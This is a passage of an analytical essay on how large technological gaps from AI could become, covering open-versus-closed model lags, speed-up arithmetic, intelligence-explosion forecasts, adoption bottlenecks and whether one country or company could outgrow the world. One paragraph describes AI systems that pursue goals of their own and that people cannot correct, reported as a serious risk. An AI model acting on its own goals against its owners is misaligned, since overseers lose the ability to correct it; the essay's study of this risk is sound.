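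Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and was not the best at hacking when it was new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged behind the best models by more than seven months on long attacks.

Neither estimate includes models that companies keep to themselves. For instance, OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from an unreleased model, so comparing release dates cannot show how far ahead it was. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that were unusually large advances. A later joint British and American test of offensive hacking suggests that the gap was still large. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open model, did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse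 than the leading American models.

Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models* concludes that the lag is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, although private testers may have used hosting services that made the open models perform worse. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

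When the leaders improve quickly, even a follower a few months behind can be much weaker. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a broad index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, at a time when the best closed model scored 60.

### From months to years of progress

A lag multiplied by the speed-up gives the equivalent years of progress at the old rate. The table includes a speed-up of 1.35, roughly what Anthropic's figures implied for its own research in August 2026.

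| Lag | Speed-up of 1.35 | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| 7 months | 9 months | 5.8 years | 58 years |
| 1 year | 16 months | 10 years | 100 years |

A hundredfold speed-up, which would make a four-month lead worth 33 years, is an extreme assumption. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models what happens once AI takes over AI research. It estimates about a 40 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress within four months, and about a 10 per cent chance of at least ten years. A four-month lead could therefore be worth three years, but it is unlikely to be worth ten, let alone 33. These odds are rough because the model's parameters are partly guesses.

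The difference 33 years makes depends on the technology. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, it less than doubles in 33 years. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 90,000 over the same period.

The figures in the table also hold only while the leader keeps up its pace. Suppose a leader makes progress ten times as fast for one year and then returns to the old rate, and a follower always reaches the same level four months later. At first, the lead equals four months of progress at the old rate. Four months into the fast year it equals 40 months, and it stays there until the year ends. Four months after that, it is back to four months. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it used the fast year to get something that rivals can't copy.

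The calculation overstates the gap in anything that people have to build, test or install. An AI company might design 33 years' worth of new drugs in four months, but if the trials take six years, nobody can use the drugs until the trials end. A rival that obtains the designs four months later can run its own trials and finish four months behind. Similarly, a leader that has designed a much better chip must use the same chips as its rival until somebody builds a factory for the new ones.

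On the other hand, the calculation understates the gap if the leader can stop the copying, because the lead then keeps growing. Secrecy may also become easier. In a reply to Davidson under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter points out that most leaks come from people. If AI instances did all the research, no employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. This is plausible for research methods but less so for the finished product, because customers can study it and train their own models on its answers.

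Copying could also get faster. A follower that has the previous best AI model can use millions of instances of it to work out how a new one was made. The current lag of a few months reflects how fast people and current models can do this, and nobody knows whether it would shrink in proportion as AI improves.

### Companies, countries and people

The lags above measure one of several kinds of technological gap in AI, the one between developers of the leading models and everybody else. Other companies can close this gap by copying or by doing the same research later, and many that can't build a leading model can rent one.

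Publishing a model's parameters does much less for a country short of chips, electricity and data centres than for one that has plenty. Two countries that download the same model have the same technique, but if one has a hundred times the computing power, it can run a hundred times as many instances. Its research would go ten times as fast with λ at 0.5, and about two and a half times as fast with λ at 0.2. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern with older technologies, which reached poor countries without becoming widely used there.

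A gap could also open between AI systems and people. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI researchers that spend the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics discovered five years earlier. No person could follow their work, and buying more chips would not help. As long as the systems do what their owners ask, the owners can use the resulting techniques, as patients can use drugs they don't understand. The gap becomes one between two parties only if the systems pursue goals of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard this as a serious risk, because people can't reliably correct behaviour they no longer understand.

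### The case for large and fast gaps

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. They use a version of the idea production equation with diminishing returns to research, and estimate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, almost doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in total, which is enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

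The equation leaves out laboratories and the time that experiments take, so they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which is still far below their projection. They argue that AI could make up for scarce experiments by simulating some, reusing old data, and designing the rest very carefully. They also note that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine stood still.

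The last argument holds for the average across fields, but a century of progress in mathematics would not give a country better ships or vaccines, which depend on the slow fields. The allowance for experiments is also a guess.

Davidson explains how a small lead could grow even if everybody had the same technology. If AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, and a larger economy then grows at a higher percentage rate. This gives the same hyperbolic curve as Kremer's simple model. Suppose two countries don't trade, and start with 60 and 40 per cent of their combined output. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown threefold, which leaves the larger with 98 per cent of the total.

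Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

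Davidson finds copying a more serious objection. AI labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the leading country. American companies would compete to sell AI services to, say, German manufacturers, whose workers would then build the new machines in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. He concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop copying. He thinks an alliance that wanted to exclude authoritarian rivals might make that effort, and notes that export controls on AI chips are already a step in this direction.

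A single company would find this harder. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about 400 trillion dollars. A company that started with one trillion would have to double it every month for nine months to overtake the rest of the world, if the rest did not grow. He first expected a doubling time of about a year, but later added that rapid progress in AI software could make monthly doubling more plausible.

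A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to take scarce resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention minerals, patents and sites for power stations, and both essays mention solar energy in space. The leader could then keep an advantage even after the follower caught up technologically, as it did four months after the fast year ended in the example. But rivals would see much of this happening and could object, compete for the same resources or use force. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

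### The case for slow spread

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades, a view he sets out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor. In this account, as *Lab vs. Life* describes it, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into a product, people choose to use it, and organisations then change their procedures, rules and habits to make good use of it. Each step depends on the earlier ones, and what people learn from using a product leads to further inventions.

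A hospital that adopts a program for reading scans is an example of why the last step is slow. It can buy the program in a day, but before doctors rely on it, somebody has to test it on the hospital's own patients, decide who is liable for mistakes and retrain the staff. A better program doesn't remove this work, and may require the hospital to repeat some of it.

Economists who stress bottlenecks also expect slow change, because the steps that AI can't speed up limit the pace of the whole process. This seems to have happened in software, where programmers using AI wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software.

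The history of adoption supports the claim that widespread use takes a long time, but gives less support to the idea that gaps will therefore be small. A gap opens later when the leading country is slow to adopt a technology, but it also lasts longer when other countries are slow to adopt it. Poor countries continued to lag in using older technologies even after those technologies had reached them.

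### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is largely about where the knowledge needed for further progress comes from. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account with AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in a research laboratory in relative isolation. If AI can learn what it needs from computer experiments, a company can improve it very quickly without releasing anything, but if it has to learn from doctors, factories and customers, it can improve only as fast as they adopt it.

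This premise also affects how easily others can copy the lead. A company that needs customers has to sell them products, which rivals can buy and study, whereas a company that needs only its own data centre can keep its methods secret. The conditions that would make progress fastest would also make it hardest to copy, so a middle estimate of speed may still be compatible with very different gap sizes.

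The answer probably differs between fields. AI has made rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the results. In medicine and manufacturing, much of the knowledge comes from treating patients and running production lines. The evidence therefore favours the first view for software and the second for most physical technology, at least until AI can run laboratories and factories with little human help.

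### A gap of years between parties in contact

After the sea rose, the Tasmanians could not copy the mainland's technology or even know what they lacked. Rivals in AI, by contrast, start with almost the same technology and usually hear about an advance within months. They can respond by copying it, buying it, cutting off the leader's supplies or attacking its data centres. According to the reply to Davidson, even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

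Contact also limits the size of the gap. Smiths in the Old World were making iron more than 2,000 years before Europeans reached the Americas, where people made none. To get 2,000 years ahead of a follower that copies each advance four months later, a leader would have to speed up its progress 6,000-fold. But technology advances far more in a year now than it did in antiquity, so even a lead of 30 modern years could be decisive in war or trade.

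The speed of the change makes it harder to adapt to. The technological gap between Tasmania and mainland Australia grew over about 400 generations, whereas a gap in AI could open in less time than an engineering degree takes. Even a country that copied every new model within a week would have to train people, rewrite rules and build power stations. If this takes the leader three years and the follower eight, the follower will be five years behind in using AI. If progress is ten times faster than before, those five years equal fifty years of progress at the old rate.
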